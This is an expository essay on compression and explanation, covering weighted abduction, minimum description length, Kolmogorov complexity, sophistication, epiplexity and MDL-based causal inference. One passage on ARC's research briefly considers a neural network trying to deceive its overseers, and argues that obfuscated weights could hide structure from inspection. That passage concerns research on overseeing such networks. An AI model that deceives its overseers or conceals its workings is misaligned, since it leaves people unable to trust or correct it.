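Abduction is reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them. In the late 1980s Jerry Hobbs and colleagues proposed weighted abduction as a way for computers to interpret sentences. The program translates a sentence into logic and tries to prove each part from its knowledge base. It can also assume a part without proof, which adds a cost. The proof with the lowest total cost is the interpretation.

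Norvig and Wilensky (1990), in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation*, assigned their own costs to the assumptions needed to interpret "The box is in the pen." Assuming that there is a box costs $10, assuming that there is a pen costs $10, and assuming that one is in the other costs $3, for a total of $23. Interpreting the pen as a fenced enclosure reduces the total to $20.80, partly because "pen" and "in" both require an enclosure and the program counts the cost of that assumption only once.

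For "The pen is in the box", though, the readings of "pen" as a writing pen, a fenced enclosure and a female swan all score 20.80. To get the obvious answer, Norvig and Wilensky had to change the numbers in the rules by hand. They also objected to using a single number to measure both how much one has to assume and how well the assumption explains the facts. Real magic would perfectly explain how a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, but it requires assuming a great deal, while sleight of hand requires assuming little but leaves the details open.

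A two-part code keeps these two quantities separate until the end, and it can add them because both are measured in bits. This answers part of the objection. The other part is that "sleight of hand" may satisfy a casual spectator as an explanation but not a rival who wants to steal the trick, yet the total number of bits is the same for both.

Scoring explanations in bits also gives meaning to the difference between two scores. Norvig and Wilensky imagined a driver who hears a traffic officer say either "Don't stop" or "Don't. Stop." Weighted abduction picks the reading with the lower score, however small the difference. If the scores were code lengths based on correct probabilities, a difference of one bit would mean odds of only 2 to 1, and the driver would know to look for more evidence.

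Charniak and Shimony (1990), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, supplied this meaning for a simpler variant in which each assumption has a fixed cost. They proved that finding the lowest-cost proof is equivalent to finding the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event in terms of its direct causes. In a companion paper, *A New Algorithm for Finding MAP Assignments to Belief Networks*, Shimony and Charniak set each cost equal to the negative logarithm of a probability, which makes it a code length. The most probable combination of causes and effects therefore has the lowest total cost.

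*A linear constraint satisfaction approach to cost-based abduction* gives the example of a house that is dark and quiet. The possible assumptions, with their costs, are that no one is home (7), there is a blackout (10), there are no good shows on television (6), and the radio is playing bad songs (3). The lowest-cost proof is that no one is home, which explains why the lights, the television and the radio are all off. If the costs are in bits, the assumption that no one is home has a probability of 1/128, and the blackout has a probability of 1/1024.

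Hobbs's costs are harder to interpret as code lengths. *Implementing Weighted Abduction in Markov Logic* (Blythe, Hobbs and colleagues, 2011) compares "The smart man is tall" with "The tall man is smart", which has the same logical form. In the first sentence, the listener should use "smart" to work out which man the speaker means, so assuming it without proof has a high cost, while "tall" is new information and has a low cost. In the second, the costs are reversed. They represent how useful it is to prove something rather than how probable it is.

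### Learning the costs

If someone sets the costs by hand, a ranking based on them may reflect little more than that person's opinion of the answer. Blythe and colleagues noted that the lack of a probabilistic meaning also made it hard to learn the costs from data. Their remedy was to translate weighted abduction into Markov logic, in which each formula has a weight, and a situation becomes less probable as it breaks more heavily weighted formulas. They proposed the following value for the weight that Hobbs's method attaches to a possible explanation:

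v = log P / log P0

P is the probability that this explanation is the right one, and P0 is the probability that none of the known explanations is right. The weight is the code length for P divided by the code length for P0. If P is 1/2 and P0 is 1/16, the code lengths are 1 bit and 4 bits, so the weight is 0.25. With any weight below 1, the explanation takes fewer bits than assuming the fact outright.

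Markov logic already had methods for learning weights by maximizing the probability of training data, which is equivalent to minimizing the data's code length. Blythe and colleagues got good results on fourteen published examples. These examples tested the translation more than the learning, since the program had little knowledge beyond the rules that each example required.

Others worked on learning the costs directly. In *Online Large-margin Weight Learning for First-order Logic-based Abduction*, Inoue, Yamamoto and colleagues (2012) observed that researchers had paid little attention to how a program could learn to rank explanations, and proposed a supervised method. In *Backpropagation Learning for Weighted Abduction*, Yamamoto, Inoue and colleagues (2012) treated the costs in a proof as a neural network, so that a program could calculate how much each cost contributed to an error and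 adjust that cost. These methods address the complaint about hand-set numbers, but supervised learning needs examples with known answers, which for Nixon would have to include some Republican Quakers.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns the rules themselves from examples, and in the early 1990s Stephen Muggleton and colleagues proposed judging such rules by compression. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) shows why a length penalty helps. If one example has the wrong label, a program that must fit every example needs an extra clause for that example alone. Minimizing the combined length of the program and the data given the program removes such clauses, because a clause that covers a single example usually adds more length to the program than it saves in describing the data.

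The paper compares its measure to the compression score in Aleph, an older ILP system. Aleph's score gives a rule one point for each positive example it covers, and subtracts a point for each negative example it covers and for each condition in the rule. In the bird data, restricting "birds fly" to birds that are not penguins subtracts one point for the added condition but avoids losing 50. Counting a condition the same as an example is a convention, though. Listing 50 exceptions among 1,000 birds takes about 5.6 bits per exception, roughly the same as one word in the 64-word language. Listing 50 among a million birds takes about 15.6 bits per exception, while the word still takes the same number of bits.

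Methods that count bits can also give different results. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) applies Wallace's version of the two-part code to rules with probabilities, and compares it with an earlier ILP system based on MDL. The two performed similarly on noisy data, but the newer method predicted more accurately overall and needed fewer examples. Part of its advantage came from an explicit prior preference for more general programs, built into the code for hypotheses.

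## Shortest programs, and how to separate structure from noise

A two-part code needs a language for hypotheses, and people usually design one for the problem at hand, such as a short vocabulary for rules about birds. Any pattern the language cannot express counts as noise. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using a general-purpose programming language instead, which can express any pattern a computer can produce.

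The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and U is a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. Solomonoff suggested that the shortest program is the ultimate model of the data it prints.

Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 over and over, and a loop that prints it takes 43 characters in his notation, or 344 bits at eight bits per character. The second records the tosses of a fair coin. Its shortest program is almost certainly a print command followed by the whole string, so K is slightly more than 10,000 bits. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. If it has exactly 2,000 ones, it is one of about 2^7213 such strings. A program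 can list them all and print the one at a given position, so K is a little over 7,213 bits.

K can also be used to define what it means for a single sequence to be random. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random infinite sequence as one that passes every statistical test a computer can carry out. This turned out to be equivalent to saying that no program can shorten any opening stretch of the sequence by more than some fixed number of bits.

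### The invariance theorem

K seems to depend heavily on the choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses the fact that one computer can simulate another. Suppose the shortest program for x in language A takes 5,000 bits, and an interpreter for A, written in B, takes 100,000 bits. Putting the interpreter in front of the program gives a 105,000-bit program for x in B. The same interpreter works for every x, so K_B(x) is never more than K_A(x) + 100,000. An interpreter for B written in A gives a bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. For very long strings c is negligible, but for short ones it can exceed all the lengths being compared.

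### Why no program can compute K

Running every program in order of length until one prints x does not work in general as a way to find K(x), because some programs run forever and no general method can tell which. A short program that is still running might eventually print x, or it might never do so.

A proof by contradiction also rules out cleverer methods. Suppose some program could compute K for every string. We could then write a second program that uses it to check all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. If the second program, with the first included, took 50,000 bits, it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. The same contradiction arises however long the original program is, because we can raise the threshold far above its length by adding only a few digits.

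Upper bounds on K are easy to get, since any program that prints x provides one. Lower bounds are much harder. Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, although nearly all long strings are far more complex than that.

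### Separating structure from noise

K measures how much there is to describe, whether or not any of it is interesting. In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans compare television broadcasts. A simple repeating pattern has low complexity and white noise has the highest possible, but nobody would watch either for long. The broadcasts people watch, with faces, landscapes and plot twists, have intermediate complexity. White noise needs an enormous program because every pixel has to be reproduced, even though all there is to understand about it is that each pixel is random.

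Kolmogorov's own remedy was to split the description into a model and a remainder. The model is a set S of strings that contains x, and its length is K(S), the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S. Picking x out of the set then takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the smallest remainder that one can achieve with a model of at most α bits:

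h_x(α) = min { log2 |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }

Suppose the earlier string with 2,000 ones has no other pattern. Suppose also that a program listing all 10,000-bit strings takes 100 bits, and that one listing only those with 2,000 ones takes 130.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Strings with 2,000 ones | 130 | 7,213 | 7,343 |
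| A small part of that list | 1,130 | 6,213 | 7,343 |
| The string alone | 7,343 | 0 | 7,343 |

The structure function falls steeply between 100 and 130 bits, because those 30 extra bits of model shorten the remainder by 2,787 bits. After that, each extra bit of model shortens the remainder by only one bit. The third model, for example, uses 1,000 bits to specify roughly where the string is in the list, which moves those bits from the remainder to the model without shortening the total.

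A model whose total description length is within a small constant of K(x) is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare this with the sufficient statistics of ordinary probability theory, which summarize everything in a sample that bears on an unknown parameter, as the number of heads does for a coin's bias. The algorithmic version applies to a single string and needs no assumption about the probabilities that produced it.

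The last three models in the table are all sufficient. The smallest of them contains the structure and nothing else, and its length is the string's sophistication:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log2 |S| ≤ K(x) + c }

The slack c is the number of bits by which the total may exceed the shortest possible. The sophistication of this string is 130 bits. A string of fair coin tosses has a sophistication of 100 bits in the same language, since the set of all strings is already a sufficient model for it. The repeating 0001 string also has low sophistication, because its whole program is short. Sophistication is meant to be low for both kinds of string.

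It is also harder to calculate than K. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that even approximating it requires two linked searches, one over models and one over ways to pick out the string using each model.

### Why sophistication is fragile

A string's sophistication can depend on the amount of slack allowed. With a slack of 2,757 bits, the set of all strings qualifies as a model for the string in the table, and the string's sophistication falls from 130 bits to 100. Other strings are far more sensitive. Suppose the shortest program for a 10,000-bit string is only 50 bits shorter than the string, and no model except the one containing only that string comes close to the same total length. The string's sophistication is 9,950 bits if the slack is well below 50 bits, and close to zero if the slack is well above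 50. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes strings of this kind.

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a more stable measure called coarse sophistication, which adds the slack to the score and takes the minimum over all values of the slack. As *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains, the slack then acts as a penalty and nobody has to choose its value. The coarse sophistication of the erratic string is about 50 bits.

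Bloem and colleagues found a deeper problem with the choice of language. Changing the language shifts both K and the length of each model by at most a constant. K remains useful despite this shift, but the shift in model lengths can change which models fall within the slack, and the qualifying models may differ enormously in size.

Suppose a new language describes single strings as briefly as before but adds 50 bits to the description of any larger set. The model "strings with 2,000 ones" now takes a total of 7,393 bits, while the string alone still takes 7,343. With a slack below 50 bits, only the string alone qualifies, and its sophistication rises from 130 bits to 7,343. Bloem and colleagues showed that some universal computers produce this effect for every string, so that all the noise counts as structure.

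On other universal computers, nearly all of the structure counts as noise. A universal computer can itself serve as the model, with the shortest program for x as the remainder. This gives every string the same short model and a nearly optimal total length. Most definitions exclude this model by requiring models to halt on every input, which a universal computer doesn't do. But one can add a timer that stops every computation after some enormous number of steps. The computer then always halts, and it still prints any string whose shortest program finishes in time. Bloem and colleagues proved that for some choices of language, this model is selected for all ordinary strings. The score then counts only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack.

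In *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), the same researchers concluded that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. Their argument for impossibility is informal, and they say they would be happy to be proved wrong. Their proofs use contrived languages, but excluding those would require defining which languages for programs count as natural, and the theory does not provide such a definition.

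### Adding time limits

Both K and sophistication ignore how long a program takes to run. The simplest correction is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t may depend on the length of x. Unlike K, it is computable in principle, because one can run every program up to a given length for t steps.

Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest length needs to print it. Coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program just copies them out, and the 0001 string is shallow too. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run.

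*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2017) shows that logical depth is closely related to sophistication through the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of n bits can run before halting. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Roughly, a string with n bits of sophistication has a logical depth equal to the busy beaver function of n. Anything that a short program can print in a feasible time therefore has very low sophistication, however intricate it looks.

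Time limits alone do not solve this problem. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. If one stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, K^t of the output is only a little over 256 bits, because the generator is short and fast. But without the seed, the output is as unpredictable as a million coin tosses.

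Replacing K with K^t in the definition of sophistication doesn't work either. Finzi and colleagues showed that this makes the score nearly the same for every string. The timer trick applies again, because a universal computer that stops after t steps is a short model that always halts, and the remainder is the shortest fast program for x.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring a source of data instead of an individual string. Let X be a random dataset. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of any dataset, and also generate random ones, within T steps, choose the one that minimizes

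|P| + E[log2 (1/P(X))]

where E is the average over the datasets that the source may produce. This is the two-part code of minimum description length with a limit on computing time. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of X, short for "epistemic complexity". The average length of the remainder is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that someone with a limited computing budget can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to them.

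The definition gives the right answer for pseudorandom generators because it averages over datasets. For a single known output, the best program would contain the seed and leave nothing unexplained, but over all possible seeds, no fast program can do noticeably better than treating the output as coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues proved that the time-bounded entropy of n pseudorandom bits is close to n, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. They also proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, sources with unlimited epiplexity exist, but their proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the length of the data. Their estimates of epiplexity for natural data grow much faster.

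Searching over all programs is infeasible, so some researchers search over neural networks instead. Counting the bits needed to store every weight would greatly overstate how much a network has learned, so they count the bits needed to encode the training process.

One estimate is nearly the same as excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues apply to fine-tuning. It is the prequential code length of the training examples minus the bits the finished network would need to encode them. On a graph of the training loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

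Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) provides some theoretical support for the general approach by proving that prequential regret, which one can compute from the training run, bounds the complexity of the trained network.

Requential coding gives a more careful estimate by training a student network on examples that a teacher network generates. Each example takes as many bits to encode as the difference between the two networks' predictions. The resulting code describes the student without including the noise in any real dataset. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the first method, which usually gives values several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds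 that both require too much compute to provide a signal at each training step for training a network directly on epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15, which produces regular patterns, had little epiplexity and little entropy. Rule 30, which looks chaotic, had maximum entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, had a good deal of both. The programs that generate the three patterns have the same length and running time, so neither explains the difference.

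The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final position, which is simple to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so a model had to infer how the game reached it. The reversed data had more entropy and more epiplexity, given enough computing power. After fine-tuning, the models trained on it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

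Among natural datasets, web text had more epiplexity than chess games. Small images had the least, and over 99 percent of their information counted as random. This fits the observation that models gain more widely useful abilities from training on text than on images. But the comparison covers only a few datasets, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

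Their most informative result about explanations came from training networks to predict rule 54 many steps ahead. One kind of network had to predict the final row directly, and the other could write out the rows in between. With moderate computing power, the direct kind gave the shorter total description. It apparently learned how the moving shapes travel and collide, and its epiplexity rose with more computing power. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step kind gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. The rule is all one needs to know if there is enough time to apply it at every step, but with less time a longer explanation in terms of shapes and collisions is better.

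Epiplexity therefore doesn't give a single measure of how much structure something contains, and its designers did not intend it to. It depends on the time limit, and in practice on the kind of network and how it is trained. It also retains some of the instability that Bloem and colleagues found. If a short program and a long one give nearly the same total, a small change of language can determine which has the smaller total, and so change the epiplexity a great deal.

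### AlphaZero and the case for watching training

ARC faces the same problem with neural networks. It wants estimates that rely on a network's structure instead of samples of its outputs. It calls these mechanistic estimates, a newer name for heuristic explanations that yield a number. Its methods work best on networks with random weights. For a trained network, they need information about the structure that training put there. ARC's Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the current best guess is that this information should be some kind of compression.

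Part of the reason is that any unusual property of a network shortens its description. Suppose one in a million possible settings of the weights has some property. A program can list the settings that have it and give the actual network's position in that list. This saves about 20 bits, minus the bits needed to state the property.

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed form a short program that determines every weight in the network, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is low. This program is in principle enough to work out everything about AlphaZero, but running it takes thousands of hours on specialized chips, and someone who only reads it learns nothing about which openings AlphaZero prefers or how it values a bishop.

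An even shorter program would play chess perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the calculation. At the other extreme, the trained network is a long program that chooses moves quickly. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, starting with the short training program, each longer and faster than the one before. Each would describe the structure visible with a different amount of computation, much as epiplexity does. He calls these thoughts half-baked, and says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

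Even if such a series exists, it may be infeasible to find by studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no fast method can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. (Cryptographers have proved that no method can hide everything except the inputs and outputs for all programs, although Winer describes indistinguishability obfuscation this way.) If someone scrambled a neural network this way, it would still have a short description, consisting of the original network, the scrambling program and a random seed. But nobody could recover that description from the scrambled network in a reasonable time, just as nobody could recover the seed of a pseudorandom generator from its output.

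Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a network, so this argument concerns the worst case. ARC cares about the worst case because it wants methods that would still work on a network trying to deceive its overseers. It plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. Winer hopes that whenever the network learns something, such as a rule of thumb for choosing moves in Go, the explanation will gain the same information.

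An explanation built up in this way would be long. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, wrote that a network with a trillion parameters should have an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters. ARC would learn the explanation during training and then use it to answer typical questions about the network. The explanation would leave out details with no particular structure, and the estimator would handle those by using more computing time.

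The essay he was commenting on, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, describes a danger in seeking the shortest explanation. A network might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any theory that connects the two. Rewarding compression could lead the search to Newton's law of gravity. Finding it would take a great deal of computing power and reveal nothing about how the network works. Christiano replied that ARC no longer expects to have to decide which facts deserve explaining, at least in purely computational settings, because the explanation should develop along with the network.

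This depends on explanations being about as easy to find as the behavior they explain. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls this the riskier of ARC's two main bets and gives it less than a 50% chance of succeeding. He thinks the other bet, that good explanations exist, is very likely to succeed.

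## Whether a shorter description explains more

Newton's law of gravity would be a poor account of Matolcsi's imagined network, which learned only separate facts about apples and the Moon. But the law is one of the best explanations in physics, and some philosophers think this is because it replaces many separate facts with one.

### Counting laws and patterns

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Friedman proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. He wanted a kind of understanding that doesn't depend on what a particular scientist or period finds natural. Being able to predict something is not enough for understanding, since a falling barometer lets people predict a storm without knowing why it comes. Familiarity is not enough either, because most people are familiar with refrigerators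 but don't know how they work.

Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts: how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. All three follow, at least approximately, from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws yield the orbits of the planets and the motion of falling bodies. Friedman thought that if the theory had yielded only one fact about gases, it would just have replaced one unexplained fact with another.

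Deciding what counts as one fact is difficult. Joining the three gas laws with "and" produces a single sentence but doesn't help anyone understand gases better. Friedman therefore counted only statements that people could have separate grounds for accepting, so the joined sentence still counts as three. He admitted that he had nothing "very illuminating" to say about when grounds are separate. Counting bits avoids this difficulty because the joined sentence takes about as many bits as the three laws.

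Philip Kitcher, who had found technical problems in Friedman's account, counted patterns of argument instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a pattern as an argument with blanks in place of some words, plus instructions for filling them in. One line might read "Organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P", and a geneticist could fill in the variant that causes sickle cell anemia. The best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns should also be stringent, meaning they tightly restrict which arguments fit them. Otherwise, a single pattern loose enough to fit any argument would count as the best.

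Kitcher gave no general rule for trading these quantities against each other, though he thought it would often be clear which set of patterns was better. A two-part code provides such a rule, because it uses bits to measure both the patterns and what they save.

Both philosophers applied their counts to everything scientists accept at a given time, not to what any one person can work out. Shaffer (2020) argues that neither shows how unifying beliefs this way produces understanding.

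### Compression and comprehension

In 2002 Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, argued that comprehension is compression. He treats a theory as a computer program for calculating observations. In his view, a program as long as the observations explains nothing, while a much shorter one explains a lot. This measure is the program's length in bits on a fixed computer, so it doesn't depend on who is trying to understand the theory.

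The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that scientific laws cannot be compressions of empirical data. He held that such data do not compress, because disturbances that follow no pattern partly determine every measurement. In his view, a law picks out a pattern that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 with theoretical arguments and examples of real data that do compress, using Wallace's minimum message length.

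Suppose a physicist takes 1,000 readings of four digits each, and a law correctly predicts the first three digits of every reading. The full list takes about 13,300 bits. Given the law, only the last digits need to be listed, which takes about 3,300 bits. McAllister is right that the last digits don't compress and that the law alone doesn't reproduce the data. But the law and the last digits together are shorter than the full list if the law takes fewer than about 10,000 bits to state.

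A compressed computer file is a harder case for Chaitin's thesis. It is shorter than the original and contains the same information, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this example to argue that explanations are compressions that help people understand. This account would be circular if understanding were simply compression.

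In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld avoids the circle by defining understanding in terms of what people can do. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. A logician who understands a long proof remembers the general strategy and a few rules, and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld contrasts this with a fellow student who memorized an entire proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

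Having a compressed file does not give people understanding, because they cannot unpack it in their heads. Wilkenfeld treats another objection the same way. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Paul Humphreys pointed out that a logic with only this connective is more unified than the usual ones but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only learn its proofs by rote, so the logic compresses nothing for them.

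This reply makes the score depend on both the person and the context, which determines what information is useful. A mathematician and a beginner might rank two proofs of the same theorem in opposite orders, and both would be right. Wilkenfeld suggests that one could in principle measure compression in a given context. He borrows the two-part code from Grünwald and thinks the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. But he doesn't specify the code in which a mind stores a proof.

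He also accepts the awkward consequence that a tenth-degree curve may provide more understanding of 22 data points than the true quadratic curve does, if someone wants to understand only those points. This happens when the tenth-degree curve takes less room to store than the quadratic together with the error at each point, even though the quadratic predicts new points better.

### The flagpole and its shadow

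Anyone who knows the sun's elevation can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. The height explains the shadow, but not the other way around. Description length doesn't reflect this difference. Given the sun's elevation, a list of 1,000 heights determines all the shadow lengths, and a list of the shadow lengths determines the heights just as well.

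The same is true of any two strings. Up to a small constant,

K(x) + K(y given x*) = K(y) + K(x given y*)

where x* and y* are the shortest programs for x and y. Describing x first and then y takes as many bits as describing them in the other order. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, warn that this symmetry can hide the difference between cause and effect. A correlation can therefore save many bits without revealing a cause. Barometer readings shorten a record of storms, but neither causes the other, since both depend on the pressure of the air.

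Kitcher replied that one has to consider more than flagpoles. Scientists explain the sizes of towers, mountains and organisms by their origins and later history. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding new conclusions. Using only the shadow pattern would lose conclusions, because many objects cast no shadow. Kitcher even claimed that people's judgments about causes derive from comparisons like this one.

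Someone could lower Kitcher's count of patterns by inventing a word that merges two patterns into one. Kitcher ruled this out by allowing only predicates suitable for generalizing from past cases to new ones. His count therefore also depends on a choice of language.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes another objection from Eric Barnes. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or the reverse. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of information, so they are equally unified. Yet people think the present explains the future, but not that the future explains the present. One could accept that there is no such distinction in fundamental physics, but Kitcher wanted his account to yield ordinary judgments about causes.

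Bas van Fraassen used a story about a shadow to argue that the direction of an explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know. In the story, a builder chose a tower's height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. In that context, he said, the shadow explains the height. Critics answered that the height is explained by the builder's desire for the shadow, which came before the tower.

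Wilkenfeld doesn't require an explanation to mention causes. He thinks that in some contexts, understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly means knowing that it led to the First World War. From that fact alone, he correctly guessed that the assassins were foreigners and that the victim was important. He grants that only information about causes can answer a question that asks for a cause. But his definition doesn't identify the cause, so it leaves the flagpole problem unsolved.

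### Using description length to find causes

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, showed how description length might distinguish a cause from its effect after all. Their algorithmic Markov condition applies to a set of objects linked by cause and effect, each described by a string. It holds that the complexity of the whole set is the sum of the complexities of the objects, where each is described with the help of its direct causes:

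K(x1, …, xn) = Σ K(xj given the shortest program for its direct causes)

For two strings this is the symmetric equation again, so it cannot determine which string is the cause. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore added a postulate that Lemeire and Dirkx had already formulated. Under this postulate, the probability distribution of a cause and the mechanism that produces the effect contain no information about each other. Marx and Vreeken illustrate this with the altitude and temperature of cities. The number of cities at each altitude gives no information about how temperature changes with altitude.

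If X causes Y, and no hidden factor affects both, it follows that

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X given Y))

again up to a constant. P(X) is the distribution of X, and P(Y given X) is the mechanism, which gives the probabilities of Y for each value of X.

Suppose X is a switch with two equally likely positions, and Y is the reading on a meter. In each position the readings form a bell curve, and flipping the switch moves the center of the curve. Describing the mechanism takes three numbers: the midpoint between the curves, the distance from the midpoint to each center, and the curves' width. If each number takes 20 bits, the total is about 60 bits, since describing a fair switch takes almost no bits.

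Now suppose the meter reading is the cause. Its distribution has two humps, which take the same three numbers to describe. The probability that the switch is up rises with the reading along an S-shaped curve, and describing that curve takes two more numbers, its midpoint and steepness. The total is 100 bits. One can calculate both extra numbers from the first three, so the supposed cause and mechanism do contain information about each other. If the curve's midpoint or steepness were different, the readings for each switch position would no longer form a bell curve. Janzing and Schölkopf reject this direction because it would require the mechanism to match the humps by coincidence.

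The method sometimes works for flagpoles. Suppose flagpoles come in whole numbers of meters, and at a certain hour each shadow is 1.37 times as long as its pole. Describing the heights and then how they determine the shadows requires stating the number 1.37 once. Describing the shadows first requires stating it twice, once to specify their lengths, which are multiples of 1.37 meters, and again in the rule for getting back to the heights. The description in the true causal direction is therefore shorter. But if the heights varied smoothly around an average, the shadows would too, and the two descriptions would take about the same number of bits. The method also can't be applied to a single flagpole, because there is no distribution to examine.

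Hidden common causes are a further problem. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) assumes there are none. Janzing and Schölkopf's partial remedy is to reject both causal directions if the distribution and the mechanism share information either way. They would then suspect a hidden common cause, a biased sample or a causal loop.

In practice, researchers replace K with a two-part code and choose the direction with the smaller total. Marx and Vreeken proved that, in an ideal version of this method based on K, the bits for the data are the same on average in both directions. Only the bits for the hypotheses differ, and they depend most directly on the choice of code. In the switch example, the difference is 40 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf ignore the bits needed to specify "two humps" or "S-shaped curve", because that number doesn't grow with the precision of the measurements. But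 a peculiar enough language could reverse a difference of only 40 bits.

Causal conclusions also depend on what one takes as background. Janzing and Schölkopf note that the genomes of two unrelated people have much in common, which points to shared ancestors in the distant past. Someone who already has a good description of the human genome can subtract what all humans share, and any remaining similarity suggests a closer connection.

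### Simplicity among other virtues

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by their internal workings, also face conflicting explanations. Two teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed mechanisms for the same network that each seemed valid but were inconsistent. In response, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which it treats as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The table compares some of these virtues with the two-part code.

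| Virtue | Meaning | Relation to a two-part code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives the observed data a high probability | Determines the bits for the data |
| Simplicity | Is short, or assumes few things | Determines the bits for the explanation, if measured by length |
| Co-explanation | Predicts the observations better together than separately | Reduces the bits for the data |
| Being hard to vary | No small change improves the balance of accuracy and complexity | Is a local minimum of the total |
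| Fruitfulness | Gives new data a high probability | Not counted |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws | Not counted |

Co-explanation measures in bits something close to what Friedman wanted. Suppose ten coins all land heads, and the hypothesis is that they always land the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. Encoding the coins separately takes ten bits, one for each coin, and encoding them together takes one bit, so the co-explanation is nine bits.

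The list includes three versions of simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, its description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a million numbers generated by a short program have low Kolmogorov complexity but take millions of bits to write out, and a table containing all of them might count as only one assumed thing.

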